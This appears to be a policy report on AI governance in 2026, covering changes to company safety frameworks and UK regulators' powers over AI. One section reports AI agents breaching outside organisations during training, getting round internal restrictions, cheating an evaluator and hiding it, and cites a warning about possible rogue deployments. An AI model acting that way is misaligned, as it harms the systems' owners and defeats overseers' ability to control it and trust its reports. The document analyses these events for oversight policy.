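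Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all said they could support a pause under the right conditions. Many well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms that each could verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so it would be very hard to tell whether anyone had broken such a promise.

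Readers could at least see what Anthropic had changed, because it has published a marked-up copy with every revision since version 2.2. Zhu (2026) reports in *Silent Revision* that this is unusual. He traced 710 commitments through every version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks. For 64% of the significant changes, the company's own account did not fully disclose what had changed, and 30% of the changes were not mentioned even in part.

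Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of these wholly or partly unexplained, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Nine times, a company altered the text of a file but kept the same web address or version name, so two people could download what appeared to be the same framework and get different commitments.

The figures need some caution. Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding, although its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies assessed, and no second person coded the changes independently. He also counted a commitment as weaker if it had become stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the three-quarters figure. Some of the weaker versions may be sensible, since a company might drop a test that is no longer informative, but outsiders can judge this only if they know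 about the change.

### When agents reached other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other systems without permission during training and testing. The voluntary commitments of 2023, however, were mainly about making products safe before public release.

The best-documented case is that of OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by the company, gives the dates. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a UN-backed scientific panel reported in September that between May and July agents had got round restrictions inside OpenAI, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

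Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters covered a fourth incident in September. Later that month, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported two further disclosures by OpenAI.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned of it |
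|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which did not yet know whose agents they were; OpenAI's technical report came in August |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | Unclear | By 25 September, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Unclear | Unclear | Around 9 September, from Anthropic |
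| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September, from OpenAI |

It is also unclear when either company first told the authorities about any of these incidents.

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule requiring developers to report an incident within a day of discovering it would therefore have given OpenAI until 21 July, more than a week after the attack began. To get an earlier warning, a government would also have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to detect incidents sooner.

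Anthropic published its account at least three months after the first of its three breaches. That was prompt if it had only just found them, but not if it had known since April. The White House commitments don't settle whether the timing was acceptable, because the signatories promised to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards but set no deadline for doing so.

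OpenAI did let others examine what had gone wrong. Two outside research organisations published their own reports on the Hugging Face attack in August, on the same day that OpenAI published its report. None of the older promises clearly required this much openness.

### Pauses and new promises

Companies have also slowed down without a law requiring it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

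In September, OpenAI went further and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

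These decisions cost money, because a company cannot sell a model it has not released. They are good evidence that the people running these companies take some risks seriously. But OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had caused trouble, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. Anthropic announced its pause in riskier training on 31 August, six months after it had deleted its promise to pause. Its written policy was a poor guide to its behaviour, although this time it did more than the policy required.

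Outside testers have kept much of their access too. The AI Security Institute briefly lost early access to new American models in September, but regained it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access earlier in the year. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them.

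METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. Voluntary access produced this useful warning before the end of the summer, but gave METR no power to make the companies act on it.

*Who Can Say No?* reports that in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. This promise is easier to check than the "priority access" of 2023, because an evaluator can tell whether employees see things that she cannot. Its value will depend on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

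Donald Trump and six companies added another set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An outsider can check whether a company has appointed an auditor, but not whether it has kept a promise to "commit generally" to protecting privacy. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If a signatory dismissed its auditor after a critical report, the other signatories and the White House could complain, but the company could continue its work.

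## What can existing UK regulators enforce against AI?

UK regulators enforce laws that bind companies whether or not they agree, unlike the promises AI developers have made. Regulators can fine a company for many of the harms its AI causes, and some can take a product off the market. But their powers mostly cover organisations that use AI, so a developer that has trained a dangerous model but not released it may have broken no law they enforce.

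### The main regulators and their powers

At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The table covers the main ones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority share a row because they work under the same Act.

| Regulator | Main law | Whom it can reach | Strongest sanction | A recent AI case |
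|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data Protection Act 2018 and UK GDPR | Organisations that use personal data | Fine of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; order to stop using the data | Investigation over the Grok chatbot; still open in February 2026 |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Social media, search and pornography services with links to the UK | Fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; court order to block a site | Investigation of X over Grok; no decision by October 2026 |
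| FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Banks, insurers and other authorised firms, and their senior managers | Unlimited fine; loss of permission to trade | No well-known penalty; in 2025 the FCA began letting firms try out AI under supervision |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Manufacturers and importers of medical devices | Removal from the market; prosecution | No well-known penalty; its "AI Airlock" scheme finished a first round of supervised trials in 2025 |
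| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition Act 1998, Enterprise Act 2002, and Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Businesses that affect UK competition or consumers | Fine of 10% of worldwide turnover; power to block a merger | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI; in March 2025 the CMA decided that it did not qualify for a merger investigation |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Equality Acts 2006 and 2010 | Employers, service providers and public bodies | Court order; it cannot impose fines | Support for an Uber Eats driver's claim over facial recognition; settled in 2024 |
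| Health and Safety Executive | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Employers, and makers and suppliers of work equipment | Unlimited fine; up to two years in prison | No well-known case |

The largest fines would hurt even the biggest companies. If a platform had worldwide revenue of £20 billion, Ofcom could fine it up to £2 billion. The cases are less impressive, since two are supervised trials in which regulators help firms test AI, and two more are investigations of the same chatbot.

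The EHRC has to rely on the courts. In February 2026 its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told MPs and peers about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on for work because the company's facial recognition software did not recognise him (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, transcript, 2026). She said the software was worse at recognising black faces, and that the driver could not have afforded to sue without the commission's help.

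The ICO has the widest reach over developers. William Malcolm, one of its executives, told the same hearing that its remit covers any use of personal data, from training a model to the apps on people's phones. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets it compel witnesses and demand technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. The ICO can use its powers only to enforce data protection law, so it could investigate whether a developer unlawfully trained a model on medical records, but not whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

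### What Ofcom could do about Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. One MP later put the number of sexualised images at more than 3 million (Westminster Brief). Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

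Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before it introduced or changed the Grok feature (Mondaq, *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms*, 2026). The Online Safety Act requires platforms to update their risk assessments before any significant change to their service. So the law imposes a duty before launch in this case, but it falls on the platform and covers only the harms listed in the Act.

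Nine months later, Ofcom still had not decided whether X broke the law. Its *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* reports that Ofcom found some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem X then fixed.

Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. It still persuaded Musk's AI company to restrict the app. The company stopped users from making images of real people in revealing clothes, and later blocked pornographic images for UK users. These changes came quickly and probably protected people, but Ofcom could not have fined the company for refusing to make them.

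Ofcom has penalised smaller AI services. Mondaq reports that by January Ofcom had issued six fines under the Act, including penalties against a site that used AI to "undress" people in photographs and lacked robust age checks. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, told the Joint Committee that the regulator's power to ask a court to block a website was still untested in February.

### Have ministers used the new chatbot power?

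The Online Safety Act dates from 2023, when Parliament was mainly thinking about social media and search engines. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a chatbot falls outside it if all of these are true:

- users can interact only with the chatbot, and not with one another
- the chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers
- it does not generate pornography

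In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, promised to close the gap by making chatbot companies protect their users from illegal content (Ziady, 2026, *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*). The promise went into the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April (MLex, 2026, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*).

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers bring chatbots under the illegal content rules. It amends section 216 of the Online Safety Act so that the Secretary of State can make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks*. While the bill was still in Parliament, Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported that ministers would be able to amend any provision of the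 Online Safety Act for this purpose. But chatbot companies gain no new duties under this power until ministers make the regulations.

Ministers do not appear to have done so by mid-November. In September the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced new legislation to stop children sharing nude images on phones and tablets, but her statement, in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), did not mention chatbots. In October, *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), still described the Act as covering search services and services where users share content. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a ministerial statement of 16 November (Murray, 2026), described the Act's duties in the same way. A change this important would probably have appeared in at least one of these documents, though its absence doesn't prove that no regulations exist.

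It is also uncertain whether the Act created a criminal offence of supplying certain chatbots. The law firms Clyde & Co and Wiggin say it is now a crime to make or supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. But RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* described this as an amendment that the Lords approved in March and the government was expected to oppose in the Commons. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs about the Act in May, he mentioned only the power to make regulations.

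That power concerns the illegal content that chatbots produce. Even if ministers use it, it would not let Ofcom inspect a new model for dangerous abilities before its release.

### A hospital tool that misdiagnoses

Suppose an English hospital uses AI software to read chest scans, and the software misses cancers in some patients. Several regulators could become involved.

The MHRA regulates software sold for diagnosis as a medical device. The manufacturer must show that the software meets safety requirements before selling it. For riskier devices, an outside body has to check the evidence. The manufacturer must also report serious incidents.

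The Care Quality Commission, which inspects healthcare providers in England, could ask whether the hospital had checked the software and trained its staff to use it. The ICO could look at how the hospital and the manufacturer handled patients' data. If the software missed more cancers in black patients than in white ones, the EHRC could ask whether the hospital had met its duties under equality law. The patients could sue for negligence. The Health and Safety Executive would probably have little to do, because the Care Quality Commission leads on patient safety in England.

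Stephenson told the Joint Committee that healthcare was well regulated compared with some other fields. This example supports her, because each of these bodies has a law it can apply to somebody. The patient may still struggle to work out which one to approach.

The protection is weaker if the manufacturer built its software on another company's general-purpose model. The MHRA would hold the manufacturer responsible, since it sold the device. The model's developer usually has no duties under the device rules, because it did not offer the model for medical use. The manufacturer can complain to the developer or switch to another model, but it may not be able to find the flaw itself.

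A doctor might also paste a patient's notes into an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's maker will generally say it is not for diagnosis, which tends to keep it outside the device rules. The hospital and the doctor would still be responsible for the patient's care.

### A model that can help with cyber attacks

Suppose the AI Security Institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can help an unskilled person carry out a serious cyber attack. The institute tells the developer, which decides to release the model anyway.

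The MHRA has no role, because the model is not a medical device. The FCA could ask a bank how it would use the model safely, but could not tell the developer to withhold it. Ofcom's powers over AI apply when somebody deploys it in an industry Ofcom regulates, as Breeze explained to the Joint Committee. The ICO could ask whether the training data included personal information, but the model's ability to hack is not a data protection offence. The EHRC would have no discrimination to investigate, the CMA would have no obvious competition problem, and the Health and Safety Executive would have no workplace accident.

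Criminal law comes closest, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Police and prosecutors enforce the Act and would have to prove what the company believed. A model that millions of people use for ordinary work would make a difficult test case. The offence also wouldn't give anyone the power to inspect the model or approve its release.

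After an attack, the law would apply to more people. The attacker would have committed a crime. The ICO could also fine a British business whose poor security let the attacker steal customers' data, even though no regulator had been able to act against the developer that released the model.

### The case for regulating AI where people use it

The government's case for this approach is strongest for products like the hospital software. Narayan presented this case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, according to a second transcript, the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He described AI as a general-purpose way of analysing large volumes of data and said the law should deal with particular harms, whichever technology causes them. An employer that discriminates has broken the law whether it used AI or a spreadsheet.

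Regulators can apply existing law to AI now, without waiting for Parliament to agree on a definition of AI. Because these laws do not depend on a description of today's technology, they can still apply as the technology changes. They can also cover uses that customers find for a general model but that its developer could not predict.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee, compared AI to medicines instead. Medicines can do both enormous good and serious damage, and no developed country lets companies sell them without a specialist regulator's approval. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". He added that the UK has the AI Security Institute to examine models before release, while regulators enforce the law afterwards.

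Both comparisons fit some uses of AI. A program that summarises emails doesn't need to be regulated like a new drug, and making every small software company seek approval would be wasteful. But for the cyber attack model, Narayan's argument depends on the institute, so his system is voluntary in the case where existing regulators can do least.

Chakrabarti also asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. Narayan could name only the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which set conditions for letting a computer make certain decisions about people but do not require a company to get permission before launching a model. He said most other regulation involves checking compliance after release. The ICO's Malcolm had told the committee three weeks earlier that companies must consult his office about some high-risk uses of data,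 but that it had "no veto as such".

Nobody in government seems to have checked systematically whether existing laws cover the main risks. A Commons committee asked for such a review in 2023. When Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs its successor, asked Narayan whether it was finished, he said he had not seen a single review of the gaps across AI. He said ministers looked for gaps one harm at a time and had found the one in the rules on chatbots. This approach can work when a harm appears gradually and a new rule can still stop most of it, but it is a poor way to prepare for a model that could do a lot of damage in its first week.

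### The gaps that the Joint Committee found

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, concluded that existing law does not protect people well enough. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, and recommends an AI bill and a new regulator.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the law has little reach over how companies design and develop AI. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release that poses unacceptable risks. That is slightly too sweeping, because medical devices must pass checks before sale. Narayan also pointed to a specific criminal liability for developers over models' ability to create child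 sexual abuse material. These exceptions show that Parliament can put duties on manufacturers and developers when it thinks the risk is serious enough. The finding holds for general-purpose models with dangerous cyber abilities.

Responsibility is also unclear along the supply chain, the series of companies between a model's developer and the people the model affects. The committee found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot a risk or prevent harm. The government had accepted a similar point in 2024, in its example of the recruitment tool.

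AI agents make the problem harder. Malcolm said it was often difficult to see where in the supply chain an automated decision was made, or even whether it was made in the UK. He also accepted that there are "open questions around foundation models", the general-purpose models that other companies build on. For example, the law can give people a right to have their data deleted, but a developer cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model. The developer may have to use filters to stop the model from revealing that data.

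The third problem is fragmented oversight. The committee found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so people who are harmed can have nowhere to seek redress. Stephenson gave the example of the tax authority, HMRC, which used AI to look for people who had left the country and were still claiming child benefit. In 63% of those cases, she said, the person had not permanently left. Some had flown out and returned over the land border from the Republic of Ireland, so the travel data did not show their return. She said social security might need more regulation.

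Parliament left some of the gaps on purpose, and more coordination would not close them. For example, Ofcom cannot act against false but legal material that adults see online, because Parliament decided not to cover it in the Online Safety Act.

The regulators were less worried than the committee. The ICO told it that the challenges AI poses to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. This is useful evidence about data protection, where the ICO has strong powers, but not about cyber attacks. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge that hospitals or law firms need. That is a good reason to keep the MHRA in charge of medical software, but no specialist regulator covers the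 cyber attack model.

### Staff, money and coordination

Regulators also differ greatly in their ability to use their powers. Breeze said Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. But he called the pace of change Ofcom's biggest challenge, and the Act requires it to oversee an estimated 150,000 services.

The EHRC is much worse off. Its budget was set at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to do its job, and had not changed since. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small increase in the next financial year. The AI Security Institute spends more than three times as much. The commission can demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, but Stephenson said it lacked the capacity to do the work rather than the legal power.

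The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC. Narayan told the committee he worried that criminals were automating faster than the people trying to stop them, and pointed to a new fund to help regulators build their AI skills. More money would help the EHRC bring cases like the Uber Eats driver's, but it would not give any regulator power over an unreleased model.

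Regulators have coordinated mostly by sharing knowledge. Ofcom, the ICO, the CMA and the FCA belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has run an advice service for companies developing AI and digital products, gathered evidence on AI agents and held an event in Westminster on responsible AI. It also worked with the EHRC on a fairness project. Ofcom and the ICO share an office and have cooperated directly on age checks and on Grok.

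This probably spares companies some confusion and regulators some duplicated work. Yet the EHRC, the MHRA and the Health and Safety Executive are not members of the forum, and Breeze said coordination tends to get harder as more regulators join. The members can share what they know, but each still has to act under its own law.

Ofcom and the forum also talk regularly to the AI Security Institute. Breeze said this was very helpful because Ofcom does "not have powers into that upstream layer", meaning the work developers do before anyone deploys a model.

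## How can a safety standard be made binding in UK law?

Parliament seldom writes a technical standard into an Act, because Acts take a long time to pass and to amend. It usually creates a duty or a power and lets a minister or regulator supply the detail. That detail can come in regulations, which are themselves law, or in a statutory code of practice, which is guidance that a public body issues under an Act and that has whatever legal effect the Act gives it.

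A developer could currently ignore a standard from the AI Security Institute, such as one against giving AI agents access to the open internet during dangerous tests. British law has several ways to give such a standard legal force, and regulators or courts already use all of them for other dangers, from bacteria in cooling towers to nuclear reactors. They differ in what happens to a company that departs from the standard and in how much legal protection a company gets by following it.

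### A general duty with approved codes

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff and the public from risks to health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", but it doesn't list the precautions they must take. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that this phrase means an employer has to take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

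The Health and Safety Executive describes many ways of complying with health and safety law in approved codes of practice. One code explains how operators of cooling towers can control legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. An operator may use a different method, and departing from the code is not in itself an offence. But if prosecutors charge the operator with breaking the law and prove that it departed from the code, the court must find against it on that point unless it shows that it complied in another way.

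Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability* explains that prosecutors need only prove a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work, and need not identify specific failings. The employer then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over legionella in the museum's cooling towers, although nobody had proved that the bacteria reached the public.

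A similar duty on AI developers could cover near misses. If agents escaped from a test but did no damage, prosecutors could still argue that the developer had exposed the public to a risk. If the institute's standard were an approved code, a developer that had let its agents online would have to show that it had controlled them equally well by other means.

### A duty with a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a set of steps that gives legal protection to anyone who takes them. The Online Safety Act 2023 has one, based on codes that Ofcom is required to write, which recommend measures for dealing with illegal content and protecting children. Under section 49, a platform that takes the recommended measures relevant to it counts as complying with the duty those measures cover. Ofcom could not fine it for breaching that duty, even if some illegal content still got through.

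A platform can choose measures other than those in the code, though it has to keep a record of them, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out. It must also pay particular attention to privacy and freedom of expression. Ofcom then judges whether the measures satisfy the duty. Departing from the code is not in itself a breach of the law, and the Act doesn't presume one.

A safe harbour gives companies a strong reason to follow a code and lets them know in advance when they have done enough. But it would suit AI less well, because a developer that had followed every step of a code on isolating agents could not be fined if the agents escaped by a method nobody had foreseen. If the developer discovered a danger that the code did not mention, it would also have little legal reason to act until the regulator revised the code.

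The revision could take a while. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Ofcom's first codes on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). Part of those 17 months went on consultation. Ofcom must also send each draft to a minister, who lays it before Parliament, and either House then has 40 days to reject it. AI models improve so quickly that a code that took 17 months could be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

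### Regulations and designated standards

Ministers can also write requirements into regulations, a form of delegated legislation, if an Act gives them the power. The 1974 Act lets them make health and safety regulations, and an employer that breaks these commits an offence. The asbestos regulations, for example, limit the fibres in workplace air to 0.1 per cubic centimetre, averaged over four hours, so employers know what they have to achieve and inspectors know what to measure.

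Parliament can reject regulations but usually cannot amend them. Depending on the Act, either both Houses must approve them or they take effect unless one House objects. MPs very rarely reject them.

Regulations would work well for some AI rules. For example, ministers could require a developer to report an escaped agent within 24 hours, and anyone could check whether the developer had done so. But they could not set a limit on the danger posed by a model, like the limit for asbestos, because nobody has a reliable way to measure that danger.

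Product law often relies on designated standards for technical detail. The law sets a broad requirement, such as toy safety. A standards body then publishes a technical document on, for example, how easily a toy may catch fire, and the government can designate it. If a manufacturer follows a designated standard, the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Unlike Ofcom's safe harbour, this "presumption of conformity" can be rebutted by evidence that the product is dangerous.

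The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, says designated standards "can provide a route to demonstrating compliance" (OPSS, *Delivery Report 2025/26*). Standards also make testing easier. OPSS (2025) tested 74 children's fancy dress costumes sold on online marketplaces against a British Standard on cords and drawstrings, and 61 failed because they could strangle or trap a child.

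Following a designated standard is normally optional, but construction law requires a manufacturer to declare how its product performs under the relevant standard. In May 2025, OPSS banned several companies from supplying safety glass because they could not produce the right declaration. One had also failed to do factory tests that the standard required. It started the tests and supplied the documents, and OPSS lifted the ban on that company after four days.

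Ministers cannot designate a standard for safe frontier models until somebody has written one. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, covers how a company organises its work on risk, so a company could follow it fully and still release a dangerous model.

The government is rewriting product law under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers make many of the changes by regulation. According to Cooley's *UK product safety overhaul* (2026), the Office for Product Safety and Standards proposed in March to bring its enforcement powers together and add civil fines. The 2025 Act defines a product as a tangible item, so ministers probably couldn't use it to regulate an AI model that people use over the internet.

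### Licences and government contracts

Under a licensing scheme, an activity is illegal until a regulator permits it. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes it an offence to build or run a nuclear reactor without a site licence, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation now grants. Each licence has 36 standard conditions. One requires the operator to produce a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe. The regulator can also require its consent before the operator takes certain steps, such as starting up a reactor.

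Licensing requires a company to prove safety before anyone is exposed to the danger. But it is slow. The company behind Sizewell C, a planned nuclear power station in Suffolk, applied for a licence in 2020 and received it in 2024, although the design closely followed that of a plant already under construction in Somerset. An AI developer might train several generations of models in four years.

The government can also set requirements as a customer. Since 2014 it has required suppliers to hold a certificate under Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic security measures, for certain contracts that involve sensitive information. No Act makes the scheme compulsory, so a company that doesn't want government work can ignore it. But a supplier that breaks the terms of its contract can lose the contract or have to pay damages.

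Ministers could also use government contracts to get models for the AI Security Institute. Without new legislation, a department buying a chatbot could require the developer to let the institute test each new version before civil servants use it. But the developer could refuse the contract, and procurement law limits a department's ability to demand things unrelated to what it is buying. A chatbot contract would therefore be a weak basis for inspecting an unreleased model that the government had no plans to use.

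### When a voluntary standard matters in court

A standard can have legal effects even if no regulator enforces it. Anyone suing a company for negligence has to show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused them harm by that failure. Judges look at published guidance when deciding what was reasonable.

In the 1980s, shipyard workers who had lost their hearing to noise sued their employers in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers*. The judge held that the employers had been negligent from 1963, when the government published a pamphlet called *Noise and the Worker*. The pamphlet was only advice, but any reasonable employer should have known about the danger once it was available.

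In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2011, a woman claimed that noise at a knitting factory had damaged her hearing. The noise was slightly below 90 decibels, which a 1972 government code had treated as the limit for a working day. She lost because the judges held, by three votes to two, that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. The weak standard had therefore protected employers for well over a decade.

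The AI Security Institute is working on best-practice standards. If these recommended isolating dangerous agents, a victim of an escape could use them as evidence that a developer who hadn't done so had been careless. But a developer could use the standards in its defence if they were too lax.

Negligence has other limits as a way of enforcing safety. A claim requires harm, so a near miss gives nobody grounds to sue. After a cyber attack, the victim would have to show that the model had made a difference, and English courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for a crime that another chose to commit. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for defective products without proving carelessness, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied online. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

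### How a code for smart devices became law

In March 2018 the government published a voluntary code of practice for internet-connected products such as smart speakers, doorbells and baby monitors. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code's 13 guidelines into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for DSIT, the former science department.

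Most manufacturers did not follow the code's guideline to give security researchers a way to report flaws. The security company Copper Horse has checked manufacturers' websites every year for a policy on reporting them. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9.7% of manufacturers had one in 2018 and 21.6% in 2021. The sample covers popular brands worldwide and changes from year to year, so it isn't a precise measure of the code's effect in Britain. It does show that almost four in five of the manufacturers sampled had not followed a cheap and simple recommendation three years later.

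Ministers introduced a bill in November 2021, and Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 that December twelvemonth. The Act lets ministers set security requirements by regulation. They included only three in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023, which took effect on 29 April 2024:

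- any preset password must be unique and hard to guess
- the manufacturer must publish a way to report security flaws, and say when the person reporting one will hear back
- the manufacturer must say for how long it will provide security updates

The third requirement is weaker than the guideline it is based on. Under the guideline, manufacturers were meant to keep software updated, but the law only requires them to announce a support period, and they can choose its length. Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last* found support periods for tumble dryers ranging from one to ten years. Ministers left out guidelines that call for more engineering judgement, such as reducing the number of ways into a device, and an inspector can check much of what they kept by reading a website.

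The regulations also borrow from the safe harbour approach. A manufacturer that meets specified parts of the European standard, or of an international standard on handling reports of flaws, counts as complying with the corresponding requirement.

Several groups have tested compliance. Which? checked twice as the law came into force, and reported the second check in *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*.

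| When | Who or what was checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the law took effect | 33 manufacturers, in DSIT's survey | 19 gave a contact for reporting flaws in all their products; 17 met the password rule; 9 stated an update period |
| Just before the law took effect | 70 manufacturers' public information, for DSIT | 24 gave a contact for reporting flaws |
| First days of the law | 128 brands, by Which? | 76 had a clear update period; 23 had an unclear one; Which? found none for 29 |
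| First two days of the law | 282 listings on Amazon, eBay and Temu, by Which? | 248 failed the rule on update periods |
| 2025 | Makers of popular devices at six UK retailers, by Panesar and colleagues | 70 of 81 had a policy for reporting flaws |
| 2025 | 491 manufacturers worldwide, by Panesar and colleagues | 199 had a policy; 136 of them also gave timescales |

The survey probably overstates how well the industry complies. Only 33 of the 394 manufacturers researchers identified took part, and some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply. The checks by Which? came too early to show the law's lasting effect, although manufacturers had known the requirements for months.

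The check of UK retailers is better evidence. The share of manufacturers with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025, and reached 100% at Currys, John Lewis and Argos. At Amazon UK, nine out of 15 had one. The law does not explain the whole rise, because the share at American shops rose from 45% to 78% without an equivalent national law. Manufacturers often use one policy worldwide, and many were preparing for new EU rules. The check covers only one of the three requirements, and manufacturers that have a policy may not read the reports they receive. David Rogers, one of the researchers, also helped to write the 2018 code.

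OPSS has strong powers to enforce the Act. According to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), it can order a company to correct a failure, stop selling a product or recall it. It can also fine the company, ask a court to confiscate products, and prosecute anyone who disobeys a notice. OPSS says it publishes details of such notices. Its lists for April to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 include action on plywood, toys and foaming soap, but none under the connected-device law.

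Manufacturers may still have fixed problems after a phone call or a letter. Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS Delivery Report 2025-2026* says OPSS resolved more than 14,000 cases of all kinds in 2025–26, mostly through advice and support. The law firm CMS calls OPSS's approach to connected devices so far "proportionate and pragmatic". Those lists would nevertheless give a company little reason to worry about a fine. In August 2026, officials were asking businesses how the Act was working as part of an interim review, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

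### The gambling levy

The government took six years to turn part of the device code into law. It took almost 20 to replace the gambling industry's voluntary contributions, although it already had the power to do so.

The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers impose a levy on gambling companies by regulation, but ministers preferred to let the industry fund research, prevention and treatment voluntarily, mostly through donations to the charity GambleAware. The Gambling Commission required companies to contribute something but did not say how much, and some paid £1 a year. In 2019, five of the largest companies promised to raise their contributions by 2023 to 1% of their takings after paying out winnings, ten times the usual target.

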